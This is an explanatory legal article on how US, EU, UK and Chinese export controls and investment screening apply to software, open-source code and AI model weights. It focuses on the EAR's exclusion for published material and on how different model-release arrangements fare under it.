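# How Investment Screening and Export Controls Apply to Software and Open-Source Releases

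## What do export controls and investment screening cover?

Export controls and investment screening are laws that governments use to keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals. An export control requires a government licence before anyone transfers listed goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. Under investment screening, officials review foreign purchases of domestic companies and assets, and some governments also restrict what their own investors may fund abroad. Governments developed these laws around physical goods and company takeovers, but they also apply to software, including AI models. Most of the difficult legal questions about open releases arise because a developer who puts a program on a public website for anyone to copy is neither shipping physical goods nor selling a company.

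### Three families of law

Export control, the oldest family of rules, aims to keep goods and knowledge with military uses from hostile armed forces and weapons programmes. Much of it concerns dual-use items, which are civilian products that also have military uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), while the State Department licenses arms. The EU has a common list of dual-use items, but each member state's authorities issue the licences. In the UK, the Export Control Joint Unit issues them.

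China runs two export control systems, both under its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM). The first covers dual-use items. MOFCOM (2026) used it in June to put 20 Japanese organisations on a control list under China's Export Control Law, citing national security and non-proliferation. The second is a catalogue of technologies, which MOFCOM keeps with the science ministry. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an article on the catalogue's revision, that Chinese companies may export technology by default and need only register the contract. They need a licence for technology the catalogue lists as restricted, and they may not export technology it lists as prohibited.

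Inbound screening examines foreign purchases of companies, because a foreign owner can learn a company's secrets, redirect its research or drop its customers. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury, conducts these reviews. In China, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, runs security reviews with MOFCOM. In the United Kingdom, the Investment Security Unit is responsible. It has moved from the Cabinet Office to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* of July 2026. In the year to March 2026, the unit received 1,324 notifications, called in 54 deals for closer study and blocked only one, according to BCLP's *UK Investment Screening* (2026).

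The EU leaves each screening decision to the member state, and national laws still differ considerably. A regulation that the Council adopted on 8 June 2026 will require every member state to screen a common minimum range of investments, including those in artificial intelligence and dual-use items, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026). Investors will need approval before closing such deals, according to Loyens & Loeff's *A mandatory minimum scope*. Baker McKenzie's *The revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026) gives 17 January 2028 as the date the regulation starts to apply.

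Outbound investment rules are the newest type, and the United States has the clearest example. Since 2 January 2025, the Treasury Department has barred US persons from making certain investments in companies with ties to a "country of concern", chiefly China, and has required notice of others. The aim is to stop American money, and the advice and contacts that come with it, from helping a rival build technology for military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber use. According to the Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), the investor has to work out whether a deal is forbidden, notifiable or neither. Officials do not review the deals one by one, so the program is not really screening, although it resembles CFIUS.

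Outbound investment screening is patchier elsewhere. In January 2025 the European Commission asked member states to review their companies' investments abroad in chips, AI and quantum technology, but it did not ban any. British officials can examine some outbound deals under the same Act they use for inbound ones. China's planning commission and MOFCOM have long made Chinese companies file or seek approval for overseas investments, though for economic reasons as much as security ones.

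### Four parts of a trigger

Whether one of these laws applies to a piece of software depends on what the law covers, what event triggers it, who must be involved, and what connects the case to the country in question. Most confusion about open releases comes from checking only what the law covers. A model can be exactly the kind of technology a government worries about and still fall outside a law because no triggering event has occurred.

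| Family | Thing covered | Event | Persons | Territorial link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | Goods, software and technology, especially those on a control list | A transfer, paid or free | The sender, the recipient and the final user | The item's location or origin |
| Inbound screening | A company or asset in a sensitive field | An acquisition or investment, often above a set size | The buyer, usually a foreign one | The company's or asset's ties to the screening country |
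| Outbound investment rules | A foreign company working on sensitive technology | A purchase of shares, certain loans, a joint venture or a new operation | The country's own investors | The investor's nationality or location, plus the target's ties to a country of concern |

The table leaves out some complications. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the part of the EAR that defines its reach, almost everything in the United States is "subject to the EAR", including products that aren't on the control list. An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence, though people often confuse the two. Whether it needs one depends on its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), the code of its entry on the list, and on where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

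Whether screening covers an investment can depend on the size of the stake. British law requires a buyer to notify the government when it crosses 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the shares or votes in a company active in a sensitive sector, or gains the power to pass or block the company's resolutions, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK government confirms changes to NSIA mandatory notification sectors* (2026). In March 2026 there were 17 such sectors, according to the UK government's *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined* (2026), and artificial intelligence is one of them. The government plans to narrow that sector so that a firm does not fall into it merely by using an AI system licensed from someone else.

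Investment rules also cover more investors than the word "foreign" suggests. The British regime applies to buyers of any nationality, including British ones. UK investors took part in 52 per cent of the deals that officials called in during the year to March 2026, and Chinese investors in 30 per cent, according to BCLP. The new EU regulation will cover an investor based inside the EU if someone outside it has ultimate control, according to the European Commission's *EU strengthens its foreign investment screening framework* (2026). Under the US outbound rule, a "US person" can be a foreign citizen who is in the United States.

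Export control differs most from the other two in its territorial reach, because it follows the item. US-origin software stays subject to the EAR wherever it is. Foreign-made software can also be subject to the EAR, for instance when controlled American code makes up more than 10 or 25 per cent of its value, depending on the destination. China's controls have a similar reach. MOFCOM's June notice forbade people and organisations outside China to pass Chinese-origin dual-use items to the 20 Japanese organisations. Investment rules apply to a company, an asset or an investor, and do not follow each copy of a program.

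### Code, weights and access

Programmers write source code, which is text in a programming language that a person can read and edit. A compiler turns it into object code, the form that a machine runs. Under the EAR, releasing controlled source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export (a "deemed export"), but releasing the object code there does not.

"Technology" has a narrower meaning in export law than in ordinary speech. BIS defines it as information, in any form, that is necessary for activities such as developing, producing, using or repairing an item. A blueprint for a chip is technology, and so is an engineer's explanation of the chip over the telephone, but the finished chip is a commodity.

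AI models fit this scheme awkwardly. A model consists of code, often fairly short, and weights, which are the numbers it learns in training, frequently billions of them. Without trained weights, a model produces meaningless outputs, as BIS put it in a January 2025 rule. But programmers don't write weights the way they write source code, and weights are not obviously instructions for making anything either. For its own purposes, BIS classified the weights of the most advanced closed models as technology, listing them under ECCN 4E091. (The E marks a technology entry, while software entries have a D.) The agency announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, but the National Law Review pointed out that the text was still in the regulations more than a year later.

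Regulators are interested in model weights because they are much harder to make than to copy. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, while copying the resulting weights takes only an ordinary computer and an internet connection. BIS reasoned that if weights leaked even once, it would be difficult to stop them from spreading across the world, and that whoever held them could more easily remove the developer's safeguards.

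Open-source software has public source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. It is not necessarily open-source, because its developer may keep the training code and data private or attach conditions to the licence. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private, and customers normally use the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another.

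Someone who downloads a model has a complete copy. With suitable hardware, they can run it, retrain it and pass it on, and the developer has no practical way to take it back. Someone who uses a model through an API sends a question to the developer's servers, which keep the weights, run the model and return only the answer. The leading American models mostly work this way, so their developers can attach conditions to access or cut it off, while users can download the leading Chinese models and host them anywhere. The National Law Review treats this difference as central to the legal risks of each. For export law, a download plainly moves a copy of something, but it is much harder to say whether remote use moves anything that the law controls.

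### Deals and transfers

Export controls can cover transfers, including free ones, whereas investment screening covers only acquisitions and financing. Nearly all of the legal position of open releases follows from this difference.

Suppose an American company posts a new model's weights on a public website, and somebody in Shanghai downloads them. CFIUS has no deal to review, because nobody has bought shares in the company, lent it money or formed a joint venture with it. The outbound rule does not apply either, because the company has put no money into a foreign business. Paid dealings can also fall outside that rule. When asked about technology licensing, consulting and procurement contracts, the Treasury Department answered that the rule does not cover activities other than the listed kinds of investment, unless someone undertakes them to evade the rule.

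Export law, by contrast, covers the release by default. A file has left the United States, and the EAR's definition of an export includes sending an item out of the country "in any manner", even for free. Without an exclusion, the company would have to check whether it needed a licence. The release falls outside the EAR because the regulations exclude "published" material, which BIS defines as unclassified technology or software that is available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination.

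Investment law does not cover an open release because no deal has taken place, and export law does not cover it because of an exclusion in a regulation. The government can narrow that exclusion, as it already has for some encryption software. Investment law has no equivalent provision to narrow, so legislators would have to drop the requirement of a deal to cover open releases, and it is hard to see how the result would still be investment law.

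Export controls and investment screening can each apply without the other. If the American company keeps its weights unpublished and emails them free of charge to a single research partner abroad, there is still no investment to screen, but the publication exclusion no longer applies and the company may need an export licence. If a foreign fund buys 30 per cent of a British AI company that publishes all its models, the purchase crosses the 25 per cent threshold. The fund must then notify the government if the company's work falls within the AI sector, even though the fund could have downloaded the models without paying.

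Investment screening and export controls partly overlap. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) notes that the British Act covers assets as well as companies, including ideas, information and intellectual property with a link to the UK. An investment law can therefore apply to a deal over code alone, although the deal must still involve an acquisition. In China, export rules can also apply to acquisitions. Since 16 October 2026, exporters of certain technologies have had to register with MOFCOM beforehand, including when the technology's owner or actual controller changes to a foreign entity, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A foreign purchase of a Chinese AI company could therefore trigger both a security review of the investment and an export filing.

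## When does sending software abroad count as an export under US law?

Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), whoever sends software abroad has to work out whether the transfer needs a licence. They first check whether the software is subject to the EAR, what its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) is, and whether the planned act is an export or something the regulations treat like one. They then check whether the destination, the recipient or the intended use requires a licence.

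### Is the software subject to the EAR?

Section 734.3 of BIS's *Part 734* makes nearly everything in the United States subject to the EAR, including a program on a laptop in Ohio whose author has no plan to send it abroad. But BIS's encryption guidance explains that the EAR imposes no obligations over an item until somebody exports, reexports or transfers it.

Besides published material, the same section excludes information in patents, the content of university courses, and research whose results the researchers intend to publish. A laboratory that decides to keep its code proprietary loses the research exclusion.

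Foreign-made software can be subject to the EAR because of how it was made, as well as because of the American code in it. The foreign direct product rule, in section 734.9, applies when a foreign-made item is the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, or when it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. The item must usually also be going to a specified country, user or use. An item that meets these tests is subject to the EAR even if it contains nothing American, and the exporter must then check separately whether it needs a licence.

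BIS has written about a dozen versions of this rule, mostly for hardware. A processor made in Taiwan can fall under the version for advanced chips because of the machines used to make it. That version applies to shipments anywhere in the world, and BIS kept that scope when it rewrote the chip rules in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The version for Russia and Belarus covers any item on the control list that is a direct product of any listed American software or technology. The EAR counts software as an "item", so this version could cover a listed program that a foreign company produced directly with listed American tools. BIS also wrote a version for model weights but removed it on 19 November 2026, along with the unenforced ECCN 4E091, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports.

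### Which software is on the control list?

The first digit of an ECCN gives a broad category of technology, as Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes New 0Y521 Control on Certain Machine Learning* explains. The 5 in 5D002, the entry for encryption software, stands for telecommunications and information security. Software that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry is called EAR99, and exporters can send it to most places without a licence.

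Some entries describe what a program does. Encryption is the main example, and BIS's *License Exception ENC* also deals with tools that can attack or disrupt networks and with "cryptanalytic" items, which are for defeating encryption. Listed software can be exported without an individual licence if the export meets the conditions of a licence exception. For many of the more sensitive encryption items, the exporter may ship to a listed group of countries as soon as it submits a classification request to BIS, but must wait 30 days before using the exception for other destinations.

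Other entries cover software because of its link to controlled hardware. ECCN 4D090, for instance, covers software specially designed for developing or producing certain computers that contain advanced chips. BIS controls this software because it helps someone build a listed computer, even though the software may do nothing sensitive by itself. An ordinary machine-learning library usually has neither a listed function nor this kind of link to listed hardware, so most AI software has stayed off the list.

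BIS can also list an item temporarily while it decides what to do about it. It created the "0Y521" series for this in 2012. The Y is replaced by a letter for the type of item, so software goes under 0D521. To list an item this way, the Commerce Department needs the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, and the item must either offer a significant military or intelligence advantage or warrant control for foreign-policy reasons. BIS used the series for a kind of AI software in January 2020.

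### The geospatial software control

The 2020 entry covered software for training a neural network to analyse satellite and aerial images and "point clouds", which are sets of points that map a surface. BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) gave four criteria. The program had to:

1. provide a graphical interface in which a user picks out objects, such as vehicles or houses, to make positive and negative examples;
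2. adjust the positive examples for scale, colour and rotation, so that they vary less;
3. train a deep convolutional neural network (a type widely used for images) to detect the object from those examples;
4. use the trained network to find the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern.

The entry covered only software that met all four criteria. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advised that software missing one of them was probably outside the entry, but that separate pieces of software could fall within it if they met the criteria together. A research tool that did the same analysis from a command line, with no graphical interface, would seem to have been outside the entry. Exporters of covered software needed a licence for every country except Canada, and the only licence exception was for certain transfers involving the US government.

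The listing was due to last a year. BIS could extend it twice, by a year each time, but only if the United States had proposed the same control to an international body. The United States had proposed it to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use items. Because of the pandemic, the group did not formally meet in 2020, and its limited talks in 2021 left too little time for the proposal. BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) therefore extended the listing a second time, to 6 January 2023. Any further extension would have required the Under Secretary for Industry and Security to determine that it was in the national interest, and BIS would have had to publish the extension.

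No later extension appears in the regulations. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a copy of the relevant table checked in June 2026, still includes the entry and gives 6 January 2023 as the date the software becomes EAR99. The last amendment it records is from January 2022. An entry's presence in the table doesn't mean the control is in force, since the table also still includes an epoxy whose listing was due to end in 2016. The geospatial control seems to have expired. The software is still subject to the EAR if nobody has published it, but the licence requirement that covered nearly every country no longer applies.

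### What counts as an export?

Under section 734.13, an engineer exports a program by emailing it to Toronto, even free of charge, or by flying there with it on a laptop. Letting a colleague in Toronto download it from a private repository is also an export. Section 734.17 defines export more broadly for encryption software, so merely making it available for transfer to people abroad can be an export unless the owner takes adequate precautions against unauthorised transfers.

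US export rules also cover transfers after the software leaves the country. Sending a US-origin program from Canada to France is a "reexport". Giving it to a new user or putting it to a new use within Canada is an "in-country transfer".

A deemed export takes place inside the United States and can happen in a meeting or on a screen, because section 734.15 defines a "release" to include conversations and any inspection that reveals the technology or code. Boston College's *Key Definitions* gives demonstrations, briefings and site visits as examples. Since an inspection must reveal something to count, there has probably been no release to a foreign employee who could open a controlled folder but never does.

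The EAR treats a deemed export as going to the country where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Showing source code to an Iranian-born engineer who has since become Canadian therefore counts as an export to Canada. The State Department's arms rules are stricter and count every country where the engineer has held citizenship. The deemed export rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States or to certain protected people, according to the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule*.

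BIS does not explain in the definition why the deemed export rule leaves out object code, but the distinction fits the idea of a release. Someone who reads source code can learn how the program works and write something similar, while running the compiled version mainly shows what it does. The distinction is a little artificial, since a skilled engineer can recover a good deal from object code. It also doesn't apply to sending software abroad, where emailing a compiled program is as much an export as emailing its source code.

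Under Section 734.18, sending or storing unclassified software abroad is not an export if the sender uses end-to-end encryption of an adequate standard and does not intentionally store the file in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China. The file must stay encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party may have the means to decrypt it. Data passing over the internet does not count as stored, so the exclusion still applies if an encrypted file happens to pass through a Chinese server.

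This helps a company that wants to keep backups in Ireland, or an employee who sends a file to herself before a trip. It does not let a company avoid a licence by encrypting a controlled program and giving a foreign customer the password. Under sections 734.15 and 734.19, anyone who shares a password or key knowing it will release the software needs the same permission as they would to send the software itself.

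### When does an export need a licence?

For listed software, the ECCN gives the reasons for control, and the exporter checks those reasons against the destination to see whether a licence is required. Software that is not on the list may still require a licence because of who will receive it or how they intend to use it.

BIS names some recipients in advance. Its Entity List covers parties that it suspects of threatening national security or breaking the law, and its Military End-User List covers parties that support military uses. Listing a company does not automatically cover its subsidiaries. In November 2025, BIS suspended a rule that would include businesses at least half owned by listed parties, and it has extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). For advanced chips and related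 items, where a company is headquartered can matter more than where it receives the goods. Under BIS guidance from May 2026, a Chinese company's office in a third country needs a licence to receive them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

An end-use control depends on how an item will be used. In November 2026, BIS added one for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other D:5 countries. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips, or associated software and technology, if it has "knowledge" that they are going to such a data centre. Knowledge can include having reason to know, and BIS expects exporters to ask for evidence of the data centre's checks on its customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre later takes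 on restricted customers, its owner or operator may need permission to keep using chips it already has.

Some rules apply to people instead of items. Section 734.5 covers certain activities by US persons anywhere in the world that relate to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles or foreign military intelligence. A US person may need a licence for these activities even if the software involved is outside the EAR.

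### Is-informed letters

Exporters normally apply these rules themselves, but BIS can also send a particular company an "is-informed" letter saying that specified exports now need a licence. Several end-use controls and the foreign direct product rule give BIS this power. Under section 734.9, only two senior officials can give or direct such a notice, and if they give it orally, a written version must follow within two working days.

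On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent a letter telling Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The first is the power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. The second is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence for any item subject to the EAR when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will get it.

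Section 744.22(b) concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, while the letter covered foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown calls that step unprecedented, and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued, arguing that the government exceeded its powers. On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees and certain "trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5. Another dispute is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

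BIS can send a letter quickly, without first defining a whole class of software. But other developers cannot tell from the letter whether BIS will control their products next. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could later use the 0Y521 series to set technical thresholds for AI models, as it did for geospatial software. Setting thresholds would take more work, but every developer could read them.

### A private repository

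Suppose a start-up in Boston has a private repository containing a program that trains a neural network to find vehicles in satellite images. The start-up invites a researcher at an institute in Munich to help improve the program, and neither pays the other.

The code is in the United States and the start-up has not published it, so it is subject to the EAR, unless it comes from research that the start-up intends to publish. The program may meet all four old geospatial criteria, but that entry has lapsed. If no other entry fits, the code is EAR99. The start-up should still check whether the repository includes controlled encryption code, because one component can have a different classification from the rest.

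When the researcher downloads the repository, the start-up exports the code to Germany. EAR99 software does not ordinarily need a licence for Germany, so the start-up can go ahead once it has checked that the institute is not on a restricted list, provided it knows of no prohibited use. In 2021 the same download would have needed a licence if the program met the geospatial criteria.

The collaboration could lead to several other events:

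| What happens | Status under the EAR |
|---|---|
| An Indian citizen on a work visa reads the source code in Boston | Deemed export to India |
| The same person runs only the compiled program in Boston | No deemed export |
| The Munich researcher emails the code to Vienna | Reexport to Austria |
| She shows the source code to a Brazilian colleague in Munich | Deemed reexport to Brazil, unless an exemption in section 734.20 applies |
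| The institute gives a copy to a company in Munich | In-country transfer |
| The start-up keeps an end-to-end encrypted backup in Ireland | No export, if it meets the conditions in section 734.18 |

None of these events would ordinarily need a licence while the code is EAR99 and the people and uses are harmless. They could need one if BIS listed the program again, or if the company in Munich were buying on behalf of a Chinese military-intelligence agency. The repository probably does not qualify for the encryption exclusion, because an ordinary hosting service can decrypt the files it stores. If the start-up made the repository public, the publication exclusion would normally take the code outside the EAR.

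## Why does publishing software usually take it outside export control?

Section 734.3(b)(3) of the EAR excludes published software and information from the regulations entirely, so once the Boston start-up makes its repository public, it no longer has to work out where the code is going or who will receive it. The EU and the UK exempt software "in the public domain", which means nearly the same as "published". But EU law only leaves such software off its control list, so it is less clear what happens if a weapons programme wants to use it.

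### The US exclusion

An item that qualifies for a licence exception is still subject to the EAR. The exporter has to classify it, meet the exception's conditions and check the destination, and anyone who later sends it to another country needs their own authority to do so. These requirements do not apply to published software, so a user in Munich can forward it to Vienna or Beijing without the EAR regulating the transfer.

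The exclusion also limits what BIS can do case by case. Section 744.22(b), one of the powers behind the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, covers only items subject to the EAR, so BIS could not use it to require a licence for weights that anyone can already download. Published American code also does not count towards the 10 or 25 per cent of controlled content that can bring a foreign program under the EAR. Some other rules still apply, including the limits on what US persons may do for foreign weapons programmes and the Treasury's sanctions, which BIS treats as a separate regime.

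The definition of "published" is in section 734.7, which eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives as it stood in August 2026. Five examples illustrate its condition that material be available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination":

1. subscriptions open to anyone who wants to obtain or buy the material;
2. libraries and other collections open to the public;
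3. unlimited distribution at a conference, trade show or similar event that the interested public can attend;
4. unlimited distribution in any other form, including posting on a public website;
5. sending a manuscript, dataset or similar material to reviewers, certain researchers or conference organisers, with the intention that it will become public if they accept it.

These are only examples, so other routes can qualify. Even after publication, the section keeps some encryption software under control, as well as files that a machine can use directly to make a gun.

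Information or software can count as published even if people have to pay for it. An earlier version of the rule, found in a copy of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 734.7 Published information and software*, capped the price at which books, periodicals and electronic media could qualify at the cost of reproducing and distributing them. The current rule's example about subscriptions has no price cap, so a paid download that anyone can buy could count as published.

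The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted the present definition of "published" in its final rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). One commenter on the draft called internet posting a "loophole", because the site might be obscure and the rule set no minimum time for the material to stay up. Another warned of deliberate abuse. BIS nonetheless confirmed that posted material meeting the definition is outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The definition also does not provide for software to lose its published status if its developer takes it down.

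It is less clear how the definition of "published" applies to leaks. A commenter pointed out that the definition does not seem to address material posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed, but said only that other laws deal with such cases. A thief who posted a company's private weights on a public website would have broken other laws, but it is uncertain whether the weights would then count as published for everyone else.

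### Reasons for exempting publication

One reason is free speech. If authors needed an export licence to publish, they would need the government's permission to speak, and American courts rarely allow such "prior restraints" under the First Amendment. Litigants used this argument in the 1990s against the controls on encryption code. The argument is probably easier to make for source code, which programmers read and discuss, than for model weights, which nobody can read in the ordinary sense. Britain's Export Control Act 2002 has a section protecting academic freedom, according to the UK government's *Export controls applying to academic research*.

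Another reason is scientific exchange. The EAR has a separate exclusion for "fundamental research", meaning research that scientists intend to publish, and its definition goes back to a presidential directive of 1985. Officials accept that rivals will learn something from this openness. In questions and answers that accompanied the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), an American researcher asks whether telling a visiting Chinese ceramics expert about unpublished results requires a licence. BIS answers that it probably doesn't if the work is fundamental research, but that the researcher should assume someone will later debrief the visitor about anything of military value.

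Officials also argue that controlling public information would be futile. BIS argues that export controls could not restrict access to the information in patents because anyone can get it from the public record and pass it on. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* similarly explains that open-weight models are exempt because nobody can contain the weights after publication.

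The futility argument is convincing for a file that is already on thousands of computers, but it does not explain why a developer may post the file in the first place, when a licence requirement could still keep it private. BIS gave a different reason when it wrote its 2025 rule on model weights. It judged that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks" (quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong). BIS could change that judgement.

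### Licences, gates and selected researchers

BIS wrote most of its guidance on publication with papers, libraries and conferences in mind, so applying it to AI models often means arguing by analogy. Asking BIS may not settle the matter either, because under section 734.3(d) nobody may rely on its classification decisions or advisory opinions as determinations that an item is subject to the EAR.

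| Form of release | Probable US status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Public download under an ordinary open-source licence | Published | The regulation and BIS guidance |
| Public download, with some uses forbidden | Probably published | The regulation's wording and lawyers' opinion |
| Public download, with no rights for very large companies | Unsettled, but probably published | Analogy and lawyers' opinion |
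| Click-through terms that anyone can accept | Probably published, unless the terms forbid sharing | Analogy with subscriptions |
| Gate open to any technically qualified applicant | Arguable | Analogy with BIS guidance on conferences |
| Gate that excludes people by nationality or employer | Probably not published | The regulation's wording |
| Copies for selected researchers before a planned publication | Possibly excluded | The regulation, with some doubt about weights |
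| Copies for selected researchers, with no plan to publish | Not published | The regulation |

An open-source licence depends on copyright, which the owner keeps, and it usually sets conditions such as keeping the author's name on copies. BIS has said that copyright protections are not restrictions on further dissemination. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports many open-source projects, concludes in *The EAR and Open Source Software* that public source code, compiled programs, specifications and hardware design files count as published. A chip made from those design files does not, because the exclusion covers only information and software.

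Many model licences also forbid certain uses, such as building weapons. These restrictions shouldn't stop a model from counting as published, even if each recipient has to pass them on, because the definition concerns dissemination, and a user who may not build a weapon with a model may still be free to give copies to anyone. An article on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings, was more cautious. It said of the 2025 rule that many open-weight models would count as published "depending on the terms of their license", but it didn't say which terms would be a problem. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, simply treated published open weights as outside the rule. *The Open Weight Paradox* goes further and says that every open-weight model automatically qualifies as published, naming Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. That claim is too broad, because developers release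 open-weight models under quite different licences.

A licence that gives no rights to very large companies is a harder case, because those companies could not lawfully pass copies on. The model probably still counts as published, since the restriction is an exercise of copyright and the companies can still download the file. One argument against this is that BIS has said technology visible on a factory tour may be published if the tour is open to the whole public, "including your competitors", which could imply that a release must not exclude any company. But that guidance is about who can get in, and everyone can get the file. The conclusion is still an inference, because the guidance is about factory tours rather than model licences.

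The definition of "published" is hardest to meet when anyone can download the weights but nobody may share them. The developer could reply that journals count as published even though copyright stops readers from copying them. That reply is weaker if users have separately promised confidentiality, because BIS's answer covered only copyright and property rights in the physical medium. A clause that forbids users to pass a model to anyone in an embargoed country causes a similar problem. Developers may include one out of caution about export law, but on its face it restricts further dissemination.

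Having to accept terms or enter an email address shouldn't by itself stop software from counting as published if everyone who does so gets the file. Journal subscribers have to take similar steps. BIS also accepts that a library is open to the public even if it controls access to prevent theft or protect its users.

Some developers review each application before sending a download link. BIS's closest guidance concerns invitation-only scientific conferences, which can still be "open" if all technically qualified members of the public are eligible to attend and attendees are free to take notes. The organisers may choose among applicants by "scientific or technical competence, experience, or responsibility". By analogy, a release might count as published if the developer accepts any qualified researcher and lets them share what they receive. It probably would not if the developer rejected people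 for their nationality or made them promise to keep the weights to themselves. The word "responsibility" gives developers some basis for rejecting applicants who seem dangerous, although BIS may have meant only professional responsibilities. Relying on this analogy is risky even when any qualified researcher is accepted, because the example about internet posting requires a site "available to the public".

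Developers also give models to a few outside researchers before a public release, or instead of one. The fifth example in the definition can cover this if the recipients are conducting fundamental research and the developer intends the material to become public once it is accepted for publication or presentation. The example covers datasets, algorithms and any "other representation of knowledge", but it is unclear whether model weights qualify. The developer's intention may also be too uncertain if it plans to decide whether to release the model after the researchers have tested it, because publication then depends on the developer's own choice instead of on acceptance by an editor or conference. BIS is strict about a similar arrangement in sponsored research, where results are subject to the EAR if the sponsor's review is meant to let the sponsor withhold them.

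### Is the upload itself exempt?

Read literally, the definition covers only software that "has been made available". Software being uploaded to a public server abroad is not yet available to the public, so the upload would be an export of unpublished software. A developer might therefore need a licence to publish software that would not need one once published.

Uploading software in order to publish it seems to be exempt from the EAR, although this is clearer from BIS's guidance than from the regulation itself. When a scientist asks about sending a paper to a foreign journal, BIS answers that the EAR does not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". An older version of the regulations expressly excluded material that "will be published", as COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001) shows, and BIS said that its 2016 definition kept the same scope. The Linux Foundation's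 *US Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* likewise treats open-source software as ordinarily outside the EAR if its developers intend to publish it.

A developer may therefore need a licence to give a file to one foreign colleague but not to publish it for everyone, which is slightly odd. BIS has accepted this outcome in its guidance for government-owned research centres. If a centre's work doesn't count as fundamental research, a scientist there may need a licence to share unpublished results with a foreigner, but not "to publish or otherwise make the information public".

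The exemption is less certain to apply when the transfer and the publication are separate events. If an American company emails unpublished weights to a contractor in Toronto who will prepare the download page, the weights become public only when they are later posted. The company should treat the email as an ordinary export and check whether it needs a licence. It usually won't need one to send EAR99 software to Canada. It may need one if BIS has sent it an is-informed letter about the model, and if it then cancels the launch, it cannot claim that the email was part of a publication.

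### What remains under control

Publication exempts only the published material from export control. Posting a model's weights does not also publish its training code, its data or its engineers' notes. If a company has published only the weights and emails the training code to a partner in Singapore, it is exporting unpublished software and has to classify it, even though the model is free to everyone.

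Unpublished drafts can also be subject to the EAR. BIS gives the example of a doctoral thesis on a controlled technology that its author has never published for general distribution. If the thesis isn't readily available in the university library, BIS treats it as unpublished, and sending a copy abroad is subject to the EAR unless the work was fundamental research. When researchers publish most of a project but withhold one part for security reasons, only that part becomes subject to the EAR. That decision isn't retroactive, so it doesn't impose a licence requirement on copies already sent abroad.

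Private changes to published software may still be controlled, because BIS treats a changed design as a new item. In its example, a company alters a civil aircraft switch for use in a military aircraft. Technology common to both versions keeps its old classification, while the technology necessary to turn the first switch into the second gets the new item's classification. This suggests that an open model's public weights stay outside the EAR but that a company's private changes to them do not. Weights are harder to separate than drawings of a switch, though, because further training can alter numbers throughout the file. A company that sends a privately modified model abroad would therefore be safer treating the entire new set of weights as unpublished.

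Supporting published software can also involve sharing unpublished information. The EAR does not generally control services, but it does control technology that someone releases while performing them. For example, an engineer can explain a published manual to a customer in Hanoi, but she may be exporting controlled technology if she also describes her company's private training methods.

Security fixes are a particular problem for open-source projects because developers often share them privately before publishing, so that attackers don't learn of the flaw first. A 2022 post on oss-sec, a mailing list where open-source developers discuss security, reported that some developers in the United States were worried about sending such fixes to people in "restricted" countries. Recent Commerce Department rules seemed to exempt vulnerability disclosures, but the developers found them too vague. The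 Linux Foundation's *Best Practices for Open Collaboration Communities* suggests making these exchanges public once a fix is available. That limits how long the information stays private, but it doesn't settle whether export controls apply to the first private message.

### The public domain in EU and UK law

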